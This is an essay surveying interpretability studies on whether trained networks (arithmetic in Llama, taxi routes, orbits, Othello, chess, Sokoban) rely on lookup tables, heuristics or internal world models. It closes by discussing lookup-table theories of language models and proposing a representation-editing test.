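A language model has plenty of room for a table of small sums. There are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, so a table with ten bits per answer takes about five million bits. At the estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold more than 5,000 such tables.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =", working mainly with Meta's Llama3-8B. To find which parts of the model matter for arithmetic, they ran it on one question, replaced a single part's output with its output for another question, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded how far the answer shifted. The parts they found accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance when they replaced the outputs of all other parts with average values.

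In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No such rule determines the answer alone, but several together can. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers from 150 to 180, another answers from 140 to 160, and a third answers ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer, fits all three.

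Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the questions the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and by less on other questions. When the model got a question wrong, enough rules still matched it, but they gave the right answer less support.

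"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training checkpoints are available, the heuristics built up gradually and did not replace an earlier mechanism, so this was unlike grokking. The researchers chose the categories of heuristics themselves, and they warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

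A model that does arithmetic by matching patterns resembles a hybrid program that combines small tables with calculation. Each neuron works like a row of a table, but the row holds a pattern instead of a specific question. The row for results from 150 to 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions, including many that may never have appeared in training.

### Taxi routes and a map that seemed to be missing

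In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest", and the networks learned to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed after random changes to the streets' lengths, and a third, with 1.5 billion parameters, from random walks.

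For pairs of places that never appeared together in training, the networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, so they were not just retrieving stored routes. But making legal moves is weak evidence of having a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

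They therefore tested whether a network treats two routes alike when both end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same sequences of turns are legal after both routes. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1 percent after the other. The pair failed if any turn fell below that threshold. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones to force detours. The table gives the results in percent.

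| Training routes | Pairs treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with random changes | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to the true one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

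That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside it. They averaged the network's internal activity at each intersection to get a characteristic pattern, then matched the activity on new rides to the nearest pattern. This identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also calculated from the activity which intersection a given move leads to, and were right for 89.2 percent of the moves they tested.

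To test whether the network uses this map, they changed the taxi's position on it. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. When the taxi reached one of them, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and added the other's. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then made the correct move for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8 percent of cases with patterns from random intersections.

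Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the network losing track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 patterns in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the destination is still far away late in a long ride, which almost never happened in training, the pattern for the true position weakens and another can replace it. The network may then make a move that is legal at the intersection the other pattern represents but not at the true one. When the researchers kept reinforcing the right pattern, the score for treating pairs alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent. Many failures remained, so losing track of position may not be the whole explanation.

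The two networks trained on shortest routes did seem to lack most of the map. The same method identified only 12.7 and 17.1 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. A classifier that Vafa and colleagues trained to read the current position was correct in over 90 percent of cases, so the size of the gap depends on the method. A network can thus fail the same behavioural test whether or not it has a map.

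### Orbits predicted without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of them did not involve distance. For a learner given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

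*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the form of the data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors.

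Their networks then learned different things depending on how many past positions they were given. When a network was given two, which are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, the researchers could read the force from its internal activity almost exactly (R² about 0.999). When it was given a hundred, they could read the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly. The networks given more positions also made better predictions. These results show that the activity encodes the force, but not that the network uses it.

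Liu and colleagues describe fitting an ellipse as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". That seems too harsh, since a few numbers describe an ellipse and the method works for orbits that were not in the training data. But if a passing object deflected the planet, predictions based on the old ellipse would be wrong, whereas a network that calculates forces would need only two new positions to predict the orbit correctly again.

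### Boards inside Othello networks

In Othello, players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^28. Othello-GPT, the network that most studies use, has 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). It receives only a list of moves, without the board. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 91 million bits. Each turn offers about ten legal moves, so the training games contain up to 4 billion bits of random choices, and the network could not have memorized most of them.

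The network keeps track of the board anyway. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the researchers who built it trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity to match a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activity, did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked when trained with these labels. The researchers could also control the network's moves by making simple additions to its activity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as evidence that the represented board determines the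 output.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello, with up to 99 percent accuracy. Beckmann and colleagues cite similar findings for chess.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Othello-GPT updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. But the network may carry out those steps with many narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues and the study of orbits both cite a 2024 analysis that found a bag of heuristics in this network too. If that analysis is right, Othello-GPT has an explicit model of the board and maintains it with heuristics.

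Whether such a network has a good model also depends on the games it was trained on. On Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a network treats equivalent histories alike, Othello-GPT, which was trained on random games, scored 0.98, while a version trained on championship games scored 0.00. Replacing 10 percent of the moves with random ones cut the championship network's share of valid games from 100 percent to 5 percent, but Othello-GPT's share stayed at or above 96 percent at every level of disruption. Random games, like random walks through Manhattan, expose a network to many situations that skilled play avoids.

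In their study of orbits, Vafa and colleagues also took a network trained to predict moves on one million Othello games and trained it further to output the board. The network often output a board with some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the true board. Like a value-equivalent model, such a representation is most accurate about whatever its task depends on.

### A chess network without search

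*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a borderline case. The researchers took 530 million positions from online chess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the value of every legal move, which produced about 15 billion values. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values. The network plays the move with the highest predicted value, without explicit search, and reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans.

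Pruss estimates that there are 10^40 legal positions, or about 4 × 10^31 for every parameter, so the network cannot be a table of the whole game. It probably cannot be a table of its training set either. With about 28 legal moves per position, storing just the best move for each training position would take about 2.5 billion bits, while the network's 270 million parameters can store about 1 billion bits at 3.6 bits each.

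Yet the network resembles a table in that training compressed the results of Stockfish's searches, much as a tablebase stores the results of its generator's work. Unlike a tablebase, the network also plays well in positions that Stockfish never evaluated for it.

Its skill might come from many rules of thumb about positions, from look-ahead inside its layers, or from both. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a similar network trained with Stockfish's help. The network kept to the rules in positions very unlike its training data, but only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and Horde, which gives one side far more pawns than usual. Its ability to follow the rules therefore seems to generalize better than its strategy.

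### Planning in a model-free agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from 250 million steps of experience, without being given a model or a planning procedure. The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

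Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the 8 × 8 grid, from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it will next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's internal activity than when given the picture of the level. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

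The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and edited its plans by altering its internal activity so that it represented the short path as one it would never use. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28 to 34 percent after random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels, similar edits made it push a box along a longer route in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent after random edits.

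Bush and colleagues also found that the agent's plans better predicted what it later did when it was made to stand still for five steps, whereas waiting cannot improve an entry in a finished table. During training, the agent began to solve more levels with this extra time at about the point when the plans appeared.

The plans come close to an explicit model, since they predict where boxes will go and influence the agent's choices. The probes do not show that the agent could predict the result of every possible action, as a full transition function would. "Model-free" evidently describes how an agent learns, not necessarily what it has learned. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether ordinary agents plan in ordinary environments.

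### Are language models lookup tables?

Two arguments from 2026 apply the idea of a table to language models as a whole. One, posted on the forum LessWrong in March, tries to explain why language models do not seem to pursue goals as relentlessly as some people had expected of such capable systems. It proposes that a model is a huge collection of shallow circuits, each of which does a short calculation and passes on a result that other circuits can use. It also proposes that the model picks circuits by superficial features of the problem, which would explain why it often seems to try one strategy after another. If each circuit is too simple to scheme, safety training might be able to check nearly all of them.

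Critics questioned the inference that a system made of shallow parts must itself be shallow. Logic gates are as shallow as a circuit can be, yet one can build any program from them. So a system may behave in a fundamentally different way from its parts, and checking each part may not make the whole system safe.

They also disputed the March argument's claim that a model can remember very little because everything it works out has to pass through the next token, which carries about ten bits. A transformer's attention lets later positions read the internal results of earlier ones directly. This has a limit, because each result can only feed into later layers, and there are perhaps a hundred of these. Written reasoning removes the limit by letting the model start again from what it has written, and the March argument includes the caveat that long reasoning complicates its account.

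Cunningham made the other argument in April. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* holds that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules, which a typical model should play far worse than chess. The theory makes an exception for rare tasks that split into common ones. Few people have asked for the product of 132 and 832 and the capital of Bolivia in one question, but a model can answer each part separately.

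That exception is a large concession. Someone who adds twenty long numbers with Levesque's pamphlet also splits a rare task into common ones, and the pamphlet is useful because it contains a procedure for doing so. The theory also needs a measure of similarity fixed in advance. Otherwise, any success can count as proof that something similar was in the training data. An earlier essay, *Against LLM Reductionism*, objects that calling models "just" lookup tables suggests they can't handle unfamiliar data. The essay argues that this doesn't follow and that it conflicts with evidence that models can learn general algorithms.

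A proof of an open problem tests the simplest version of the theory. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers using almost the same formula. A method is considered fast if the number of operations it needs grows no faster than some power of the grid's size. The determinant has a fast method, but the proofs establish that the permanent has none that uses only additions and multiplications.

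No training text contained the answer, so the models could not have retrieved it. They could still have combined methods stored from other proofs, as mathematicians do. But if a proof takes a hundred steps and ten known methods could apply at each, there are 10^100 possible sequences, far too many to store or to try blindly. Choosing a sequence therefore required rules that narrow the search, though these rules need not amount to a model of anything.

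### A test that would tell the cases apart

Researchers seem most often to find a collection of rules that each cover many cases, a possibility that the choice between "table" and "model" leaves out. Such rules can work without a model, as in arithmetic, or maintain one, as they may in Othello-GPT. A network can also have a good model but use it unreliably, like the one trained on random walks. Success on new cases rules out a bare table of the training set, but neither that success nor failure on unusual cases can distinguish between these possibilities.

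A better test is to change one fact inside the network, without further training, and see which routes change. If someone finds the network's representation of a street and deletes it, a taxi network that plans with a map should replace every route that used the street with a sensible alternative and leave other routes as they were. If the network relies on separate rules, only the routes covered by the edited rule should change, and some of the new routes will probably be illegal. A table of routes has no single entry for the street to delete.

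Beckmann and colleagues did part of this when they changed the taxi's position, but they did not change the map. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plans. They also showed it levels in which walls appeared or disappeared, and it adapted its plans. The result of such a test would be a proportion, such as the share of affected routes that change correctly, which suits networks that combine tables, heuristics and models.

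The test requires researchers to know which fact to look for and how to recognize it in the network's activity. They can do this for a street map or a game board because they have the true version to compare it with, but they have no such version for most of what a language model deals with.
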